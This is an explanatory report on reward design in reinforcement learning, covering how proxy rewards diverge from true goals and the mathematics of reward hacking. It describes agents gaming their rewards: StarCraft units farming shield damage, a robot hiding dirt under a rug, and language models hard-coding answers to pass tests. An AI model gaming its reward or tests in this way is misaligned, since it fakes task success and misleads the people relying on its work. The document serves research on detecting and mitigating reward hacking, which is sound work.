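# Reward design in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and why it gets harder with more objectives and more agents

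## Reward functions, objectives and agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes a reward function to score the agent's behaviour instead of showing it what to do, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

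Reward functions are attractive because rating a solution is often much easier than finding one. Roy (2024) makes this point in a doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and also describes a drawback. A designer writes the reward with certain situations in mind, but an agent exploring a large environment will reach others, where the same reward may encourage the wrong behavior.

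### Policy, reward and return

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, I, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself.
- A is the set of actions.
- T, the transition function, gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state.
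- I gives the probability of each starting state.
- R is the reward function.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

At each step the agent observes the state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" means the new state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy π specifies what the agent does in each state, possibly at random. The return is the total discounted reward over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Roy gives a rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 0.99 in effect looks about 100 steps ahead. Because returns can vary by chance, the value of a policy is its expected return, J(π). This is a single number, so a reward function ranks all policies from worst to best, with ties allowed. An optimal policy has the highest value.

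We use a small example from Skalse and colleagues throughout. A robot can clean any of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Its policy is a list of three digits, with 1 for each room it cleans and 0 for each room it leaves, so there are eight policies. Each room has a value, and the robot's total reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. If the values are [1, 2, 3] and the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen, it earns 1 + 3 = 4. The example has no time steps, so it needs no discounting, and readers can check the ranking of all eight policies by hand.

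### Several objectives

Most real tasks have several goals. In Roy's example, a self-driving car should reach its destination, obey traffic law and avoid obstacles. Most reward functions weigh such goals against each other and combine them into one number, but multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps them separate. An objective is one of the things the designer wants, measured separately from the others, and a vector reward has one number for each objective. The return is then also a vector (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the owner in the robot example also wants charge left in the battery. The battery holds five units, and the attic uses two, the bedroom one and the kitchen two.

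| Rooms cleaned | Cleaning value | Charge left | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Attic | 1 | 3 | No |
| Bedroom | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Kitchen | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Attic and bedroom | 3 | 2 | No |
| Attic and kitchen | 4 | 1 | No |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| All three | 6 | 0 | Yes |

With two numbers per policy, we can no longer rank every policy. Cleaning only the bedroom beats cleaning only the attic on both objectives, but the table doesn't determine whether (2, 4) is better than (5, 2). One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so no other policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Five of the eight policies are Pareto-optimal, including doing nothing. Pareto-optimality rules out dominated policies, but it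 doesn't determine which of the remaining policies the owner would prefer.

Scalarisation converts the vector into the single number that ordinary learning algorithms maximise. The most common method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the best policy in the table is to clean the bedroom and the kitchen, with a score of 7. The robot should clean everything if cleaning has three times the weight of charge, and stay in its dock if those weights are swapped. The weighted sum is popular because it turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP with a single reward. However, it cannot find some Pareto-optimal policies, such as cleaning only the kitchen, whatever the weights. The section on combining objectives discusses this limit.

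A utility function measures how much a person values a given combination of objective scores. It can be a weighted sum or a nonlinear function. For example, an owner who cares only about the lower of the two scores has the utility function min(cleaning value, charge left), and the best policy for that owner is to clean only the kitchen, with a utility of 3. Vamplew and colleagues stress that a nonlinear utility function applies to the accumulated return, not to the reward at each step. A policy that receives rewards of (3, 0) at one step and (0, 3) at the next has a minimum of 0 at both steps, but its total is (3, 3), with a minimum of 3. If the designer knows the utility function and it stays fixed, the agent can learn the one policy that suits it. Otherwise, the agent can learn a set of policies to choose from later.

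Designers also add auxiliary rewards, which are secondary terms alongside the reward for the main task. Some are only hints. For example, a chess program may earn a small reward for capturing pieces because captures tend to lead to wins, though it doesn't need them to succeed. Roy notes that avoiding obstacles is instead a requirement, since a robot that breaks furniture on the way to its target has not done its job. A reward function that simply adds up its terms does not distinguish the hints from the requirements.

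### Several agents

With more than one agent, the MDP becomes a stochastic game. The game has one set of states, but each of the N agents has its own set of actions, A₁ to A_N, and its own reward function, R₁ to R_N. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions at that step. Each agent's expected return therefore depends on every agent's policy. Any of these rewards may again be a vector.

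In a cooperative task, the designer cares about the global reward, which scores the whole group. All the agents can train directly on this reward, or each can train on a private reward meant to reflect its own contribution. Working out what each agent contributed is the credit assignment problem. Yliniemi and Tumer, who study systems with many agents and many objectives, describe the hope that, with well-chosen private rewards, the whole system will behave as it should when each agent maximises its own reward.

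Private rewards can be badly chosen even in the three-room house. Suppose two robots work there, each with time for one room. The global reward is the total value of the clean rooms, with each room counted once no matter how many robots worked on it. Each robot's private reward is the value of the room it works in. If one robot takes the kitchen and the other the bedroom, the global reward is 5. If the second robot then moves to the kitchen as well, its private reward rises from 2 to 3, but the global reward falls from 5 to 3. Factoredness, explained in the section on the number of agents, measures how far a system is free of such conflicts.

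### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The true reward is a function that would score behaviour exactly as the designer intends. Designers seldom have it in a usable form. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which victory is easy to detect but so rare that an agent learns nothing from a reward for victory alone, so researchers commonly train on the game's running score. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone, are hard to write down at all. The proxy reward is what the designer writes down and the agent optimises in place of the true reward. A weighted sum is therefore a proxy for the owner's utility function, and a private reward is a proxy for the global reward.

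Reward hacking occurs when a change of policy from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, that is, when J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π). Skalse and colleagues build what they present as the first formal definition on this kind of reversal, and they call a pair of reward functions "unhackable" if it never produces one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for restricting the term to cases where the proxy was a reasonable stand-in to begin with and the true reward ends up below a stated threshold. Many writers treat reward hacking as an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions a current form, in which language models hard-code answers that pass a programmer's tests instead of writing code that works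 in general.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. The aim is to defeat the enemy, but to give the agents more frequent feedback, the benchmark's designers rewarded damage to enemy units' health or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents repeatedly passed up chances to finish off Protoss units, let their shields recover, and then shot them down again. This earned more reward because a unit that recovers its shields can take more total damage than one that is killed right away. Samvelyan's account includes no win rates, so it does not show how much true performance suffered.

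An agent can behave poorly because its reward is wrong or because it has not learned well enough from a correct one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes these cases. In the first, the designer specifies the wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In the second, the designer specifies the right objective, but the training data or the model is not good enough. Both produce a sub-optimal policy, one that does worse on the true reward than some other available policy. The remedies differ because more training helps an agent that has not yet learned to optimise a good reward, but can make an agent with a bad reward behave worse.

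A toy experiment shows both failures. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, put a simulated robot on a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and a bin. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy was a sensor's count of cells that did not look dirty, with a maximum of 24, and the true reward was the number of units that reached the bin. An agent trained on the sensor count finished with a proxy score of 23 and a true reward of 0. Osei then penalized covering dirt and ending an episode while carrying it, and mixed in demonstrations of honest cleaning. The new agent hid nothing, but it delivered only two of the four units in its 40 steps. Osei reports that one of the missing units was still on the floor and the robot was still carrying the other.

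Delivering the carried unit would have raised both the corrected reward and the true reward, so this shortfall is a failure to learn. The sensor-trained agent had cleaned nothing, even though its own reward was almost as high as it could get. The experiment used a single layout, and Osei reports one final run for each agent, so it illustrates the difference between the two failures but does not show how often either occurs.

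The two can also occur together, in which case a weak learner may make a bad reward harder to detect. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on sub-optimal policies, and that better optimisation can suddenly change the kind of behaviour an agent shows. A proxy that looked harmless under one algorithm may therefore fail under a stronger one.

A designer would therefore like the two rewards to be monotonically related, so that a policy with more proxy reward never has less true reward. This report examines the claim that this relation becomes harder to secure as a task gains objectives and agents, and that sub-optimal policies and reward hacking follow where it breaks. On this view, each new objective has to be measured and traded off against the rest, which adds another way for the proxy to put two policies in the wrong order. Each new agent brings a reward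 that has to stay in line with the global one, while the effect of its actions depends on what a growing number of other agents are doing. The claim is not self-evident for either objectives or agents. For example, Osei's penalty was an extra term in the reward, and with it the robot stopped hiding dirt.

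## What it means for a reward to track an objective

A designer who trains an agent on a proxy reward is assuming that the proxy tracks the true reward. That assumption can mean any of four things, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

- Positive linear correlation: policies with more proxy reward tend to have more true reward. The usual correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.
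- High rank correlation: the two rewards put most pairs of policies in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this by taking the number of pairs in the same order, subtracting the number in opposite orders, and dividing by the number of all pairs. It also runs from −1 to 1, and it ignores how far apart the scores are.
- Unhackability: the two rewards never put a pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, although one may have a tie where the other does not. This is the monotonic relation described above.
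- Identical ordering: the two rewards agree on every pair, including the ties.

The list is only roughly in order because of ties. For example, a proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable, but its tau is 0.

Because training selects a single policy, a proxy can correlate strongly with the true objective across many policies and still lead an agent to a bad one. Suppose twenty policies have proxy scores from 1 to 20. The first nineteen have true scores equal to their proxy scores, and the twentieth has a true score of 0. The proxy orders 171 of the 190 pairs correctly and 19 incorrectly, so Kendall's tau is (171 − 19)/190 = 0.8. The linear correlation is 0.71. Many people would accept a proxy with those figures, but an agent that maximises it will choose the worst policy. A weaker agent that reaches only the nineteenth policy will choose the best. With a hundred policies in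 the same pattern, tau rises to 0.96 and the strongest agent still chooses the worst policy.

### Hackable pairs in the three-room house

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to an environment and a set of policies. Two reward functions are hackable if the set contains even one pair of policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left the learning algorithm out of the definition so that safety would not depend on which policies an agent passes through.

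"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses the cleaning robot to test two natural ways of simplifying a reward. One is to leave out some rooms. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally valuable, with true values [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] ignores the kitchen but is safe, because the robot may clean the attic instead of the kitchen, which is just as good. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is not safe, because it gives 1 for cleaning only the attic, which has a true value of 1, and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which have a combined true value of 2.

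The other simplification is to ignore differences in value. Suppose the true values are [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy counts rooms, [1, 1, 1]. This is safe because the least valuable pair of rooms is worth 2.5 and the most valuable single room is worth 2, so cleaning more rooms is always better. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together. The proxy still ranks cleaning the two rooms higher.

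The table adds the two correlations for each case, with each of the eight policies counted once.

| True values | Proxy values | Linear correlation | Kendall's tau | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | 0.82 | 0.57 | No |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | 0.58 | 0.36 | Yes |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | 0.96 | 0.79 | No |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | 0.91 | 0.71 | Yes |

Neither linear correlation nor tau separates the safe proxies from the hackable ones. The room-counting proxy with the valuable kitchen is hackable, but it scores higher on both measures than the safe proxy that ignores the kitchen. Ties lower the safe proxy's tau, even though they are harmless under this definition.

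Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any one detail that stays in. They found no simple rule that covers every case, so the designer has to compare every pair of policies. Three rooms give 28 pairs, and the section on the number of objectives repeats the check with more rooms.

A hackable pair does not always lead to a bad final policy. Even with the valuable kitchen, a robot with time for all three rooms will clean them all under either reward. The reversal matters if training stops early, or if a time limit makes the robot choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms.

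### Why chance makes almost every proxy hackable

The eight policies in the table are deterministic. Learning algorithms commonly use policies that act partly at random, and for these the result is much harsher. Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They prove that in any finite MDP, two reward functions can be unhackable on this set only in two cases:

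- One of them is trivial, which means that it gives every policy the same value.
- The two are equivalent, which means that they order all the policies identically.

Every other pair of reward functions is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* paraphrases the second exception as a proxy that equals the true reward up to scaling. This is slightly too narrow, because a designer can also add terms that cancel out over an episode, which leaves every policy's value unchanged.

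The theorem holds because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in which value rises.

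If a policy gives every action some probability, small changes to those probabilities can move its point slightly in any direction open to policies. Half of these directions raise the proxy reward, and half lower the true reward. A small step in a direction that does both is a reward hack. Such directions exist unless the two rewards rise in exactly the same directions, in which case they order all policies identically. This is the second exception.

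A finite set of policies has gaps between its points, so these small steps are not available. This is why some proxies in the table are safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They prove this by gradually turning the reward function towards its opposite and stopping when two policies first become tied, before any pair has changed order.

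A proxy that passed the check on eight policies can still fail when policies are random. Suppose the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy counts rooms, and the robot cleans the kitchen with probability 0.8 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected proxy reward is 0.8 and its expected true reward is 1.6. If it instead cleans the attic for certain, both rewards are 1. The switch raises the proxy reward by 0.2 and lowers the true reward by 0.6. The same reversal occurs for any kitchen probability strictly between 0.5 and 1.

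Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains under two restrictions meant to keep only sensible policies. One keeps only policies within some fixed distance of the best proxy score, and the other keeps only nearly deterministic ones. The theorem still applies because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

They conclude that if the true reward covers everything people value, a reward for one narrow task will be hackable with respect to it. They therefore recommend treating learned reward functions as a means of producing a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

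### The objection that the definition is too strict

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A single reversal makes a pair hackable, however small the reversal is and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with very low proxy reward and very high true reward counts against the proxy, even though an agent that maximises the proxy will probably never find it. They note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They do worry about simple policies of this kind, because an agent may find them early in training, and the designer may then come to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward.

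They suggest two ways to relax the definition. One ignores reversals in which the true values differ by less than some threshold. The other counts misordered policies, weighting them by how likely training is to reach them, which would be close to a weighted Kendall's tau.

The kitchen example supports the objection. A robot that cleans the kitchen 80% of the time can raise its proxy reward more easily by cleaning it more often, which also raises the true reward. The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that a learning algorithm will take it. Skalse and colleagues make the same distinction, and they cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based on the reward function alone. Any weaker guarantee must also depend on how the agent trains or how far it moves from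 known behaviour.

### Goodhart's law along a training path

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study when the true reward rises and then falls during training as an agent optimises the proxy harder.

One way to measure the distance between two rewards is the angle between their directions in the space of visit counts, after removing any part of the reward that no policy can affect. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Suppose training starts inside the solid and moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it cannot continue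 in that direction, so it moves along the face instead, which may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose a robot has time for only one room. The proxy reward is 2 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen, while their true values are 1 and 2. The robot starts by choosing the attic, the kitchen or nothing with equal probability.

| Stage of training | Attic | Kitchen | Nothing | Proxy reward | True reward |
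|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| No idle time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is 60 degrees. At first, the robot raises the proxy reward fastest by spending idle time on the attic, which raises both rewards. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy reward further only by taking time from the kitchen, and the true reward falls back to its starting value.

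Karwowski and colleagues predict from this geometry that a fall is more likely when the angle between the rewards is large. They also predict that a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues, because each new face turns the path further from the direction of the proxy.

To see how common such falls are, they generated small tasks of four kinds: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions. For each task they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 trials. Larger angles went with larger falls, though the correlation was modest (about 0.29). The number of states made no clear difference.

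Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly all these proxies were hackable, yet about four in five trials had no such fall. This supports the objection that hackability is a poor guide to what happens in training. However, the 19.3% is not an estimate for real tasks, because designers do not choose their rewards at random and the largest environments with random transitions had only 512 states.

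Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. When training moves from policy A to policy B, they divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance between the two policies' visit counts. They prove that some reward within the angle θ would rank A above B exactly when this ratio is less than a threshold, sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. Training should therefore stop when the ratio for the next step would fall below the threshold. In the one-room example, the ratio is 1.41 until the idle time runs out and 0.71 afterwards. The threshold for 60 degrees is 1.22, so training stops when the idle time runs out, and the robot's true reward is then 1.33.

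The rule prevented a fall in every trial, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. It stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. It also does not find the best policy, since the one-room robot could have earned 2 by always cleaning the kitchen.

The guarantee also depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the designer assumed, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule, whereas setting θ too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary. Estimating θ takes some access to the true reward, such as expert judgements, and the section on checking a reward function describes tests based on people's rankings. Estimating the agent's visit counts in a large environment also takes considerable resources.

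### Correlation under a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from the idea that a designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a proxy that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. They formalise this behaviour as a base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This correlation compares individual steps of one policy, unlike Kendall's tau above, which compares whole policies. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

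One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the self-driving cars drive much as people do, but cars that maximise average speed block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

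This definition can disagree with the one based on a training path. If the one-room robot's starting policy is the base policy, r is 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues would count the fall in true reward from 1.33 to 1 as an instance of Goodhart's law. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the fall is not reward hacking, because the robot's final true reward is no lower than its starting true reward.

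The main theorem of *Correlated Proxies* gives a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visit counts differ from the base policy's. It is zero if the counts are the same and grows steeply if the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does.

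The formula follows from writing the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². An agent can exploit the remainder only by changing its behaviour, and the square-root term is the most it can gain this way from a change of a given size. When the one-room robot runs out of idle time, χ² is 2/3 and the formula guarantees a gain in true reward of 0.18, while the actual gain is 0.33. At the end of training, χ² is 2 and the guaranteed and actual gains are both zero.

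This leads to a training method in which the agent maximises its proxy reward minus a penalty, λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A weaker correlation r therefore requires a stronger penalty. Since the agent cannot calculate χ² directly in a large environment, a second neural network estimates it by learning to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's.

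Developers already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and it applies to the probabilities of actions rather than to visit counts. *Correlated Proxies* argues that this is risky in longer tasks, where small changes to each action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

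Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher values are better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
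| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy did worse than the base policy in every setting. Training with a penalty on visit counts did better than the base policy in every setting. It closed most of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in glucose control, but only about a ninth of it in the pandemic simulation. For the language model, a penalty on visit counts is the same as one on actions because each response is a single step, so that row only compares χ² with KL. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found an agent could also hack with enough optimisation.

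These figures are for the strength of each penalty type that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot measure true reward cannot tune the penalty this way, so the results are better evidence that a suitable penalty exists than that a designer would find it. However, the χ² penalty on visit counts worked well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions did.

The theorem rules out a loss but does not guarantee an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan construct a task in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but the theorem's lower bound on improvement never rises above zero, so an agent relying only on the guarantee would have no reason to leave the base policy. The designer also has to know r or have a reasonable estimate of it.

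Liu, Sun and Zheng argue in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the guarantee is weak against the worst case. They treat every reward function with correlation r to the proxy as a possible true reward, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This replaces √χ² in the penalty with √(χ² − g²), where g is the standardised proxy gain. When the one-room robot runs out of idle time, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.18 to 0.33, equal to the robot's actual gain. Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments.

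Both guarantees apply only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits. Outside them, even a perfectly correlated proxy may be completely wrong, because the correlation does not depend on what happens there. To stay within the guarantees, an agent must therefore avoid unfamiliar situations, including any that would have led to a better policy.

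## Combining several objectives into one number

With several objectives, there may be no true reward to compare a proxy against. A designer can have a clear preference between any two policies even though no single reward function ranks all the policies the way the designer does. Every reward function the designer could write is then a proxy that disagrees with some of those preferences, however carefully it is designed.

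### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a robot does chores for two housemates, Ana and Ben, and each objective is the amount of work it does for one of them in an evening. It can spend the whole evening on Ana's chores and score (10, 0), or on Ben's and score (0, 10). If it divides the evening between them, it scores only (4, 4), because switching back and forth is slow. A designer who cares about the worse-served housemate prefers the divided evening, because its lower score is 4 rather than 0.

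No weighted sum selects the divided evening. If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, giving Ana everything scores 10w, giving Ben everything scores 10(1 − w), and dividing the evening scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the first two policies always scores at least 5. The weights only determine which housemate gets everything. At equal weights the first two policies tie, and the slightest change in the weights makes the robot choose one of them.

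On a graph with one axis for each objective, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe such policies in *Scalar reward is not enough* as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes), where no linear weighting favours them. Cleaning only the kitchen in the three-room house is another such policy. No correct weights exist in these cases, so this problem is separate from errors in the weights, which the next section covers.

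### The average outcome and the average evening

The robot could, however, toss a coin each evening and spend the whole evening on the winner's chores. Its average score would be (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) for both housemates. More generally, random policies fill in the dents in the graph. If only averages matter, the divided evening is a poor choice, and the weighted sum should not select it.

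Whether only averages matter depends on where the designer applies the utility function.

| Policy | Average scores | Lower of the two averages | Average of each evening's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ana | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always Ben | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Divided evening | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The third column is the utility of the average scores, called the scalarised expected return. The fourth is the average of each evening's utility, called the expected scalarised return. The two are always equal when the utility function is a weighted sum, but when it is nonlinear, the best policy can depend on which one is maximised, as it does here.

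Which of the two is correct depends on what the housemates need. If they only care how much work gets done over a month, the coin toss is better. If each of them needs some help every evening, only the divided evening works. The same is true in the three-room house. A robot that cleans only the bedroom on three days in five, and the bedroom and kitchen on the other two, averages 3.2 for cleaning and 3.2 for charge. These averages beat the (3, 3) from cleaning only the kitchen, but the lower of the robot's two scores is 2 every day.

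The distinction also determines whether a suitable scalar reward exists. One exists for the average evening, because the designer can track both scores, give the robot no reward until the evening ends, and then give it the lower score. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post on an AI safety forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that this works but point out that such sparse feedback slows learning.

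No such reward exists for the average outcome. A coin toss between two kinds of evening has an expected reward halfway between their individual rewards, whatever they are, so it can never be higher than both. But this designer ranks the coin toss above both extremes. Equal weights come closest, but they give the coin toss the same expected reward as the extremes, so the robot has no incentive to be fair.

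### What a preference must satisfy

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They start from a designer's preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. A suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

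- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, although the answer may be indifference.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: the designer's ranking of A and B does not change if both are mixed in the same proportion with some third option C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
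- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on what follows it.

The first four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility for every history, so a designer could define the reward at each step as the rise in utility, but calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened. Adding the fifth condition guarantees a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. The discount factor in this theorem may vary from step to step, which is more permissive than the usual setup with a single γ.

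The designer who judges options by the worse-served housemate's average violates independence. This designer is indifferent between an evening for Ana and an evening for Ben, since the lower score is 0 in both. Independence requires the designer to remain indifferent if each option is given a 50% chance of being replaced with an evening for Ben. The second option is then still an evening for Ben, but the first becomes the coin toss, where each housemate averages 5, so the designer now prefers it.

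Minimum requirements also cause problems, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small constructed example. The three-room house shows the same problem. Suppose the owner wants as much cleaning as possible while keeping the average charge left at 2 or more. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (5, 2) is then best, cleaning only the bedroom (2, 4) comes next, and cleaning everything (6, 0) is unacceptable. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. No lottery meets this requirement, because any chance of cleaning everything brings the average charge below 2, which is unacceptable, and without that chance the lottery is the same as the best option.

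The same owner's preferences violate independence. The owner prefers cleaning only the bedroom to cleaning everything. But if the robot stays idle on half the days under either option, they average (1, 4.5) and (3, 2.5), respectively. Both now meet the requirement, and the owner prefers cleaning everything.

It seems too quick to dismiss such preferences as irrational and expect a designer to give them up. A parent with one treat and two equally deserving children may well prefer tossing a coin to handing the treat to one of them, and that preference violates independence. A defender of the axioms can reply that the parent should count the fair toss as part of the outcome, since it is part of what happened. The preference then no longer violates independence, but the reward must depend on how the robot chose as well as on whom it helped.

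### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Even without conflicting objectives, there are some tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that for each one, there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works.

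One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. For instance, a cleaning robot might alternate between two rooms regardless of what it does, and be able to vacuum or mop in each. Its owner wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, but doesn't mind which is which. If the rewards for vacuuming and mopping are v₁ and m₁ in the first room and v₂ and m₂ in the second, the two acceptable policies earn v₁ + m₂ and m₁ + v₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn v₁ + v₂ and m₁ + m₂.

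The two acceptable policies have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, the other two become optimal as well. Discounting doesn't change this, because the robot visits each room at the same times under all four policies.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth condition, since the value of mopping the second room depends on what the robot did in the first. The problem goes away if the state also records what the robot did in the previous room, because the designer can then reward it for doing something different. Many impossibility results about Markov rewards can be avoided this way, but doing so makes the state larger and requires the designer to know what the agent should remember.

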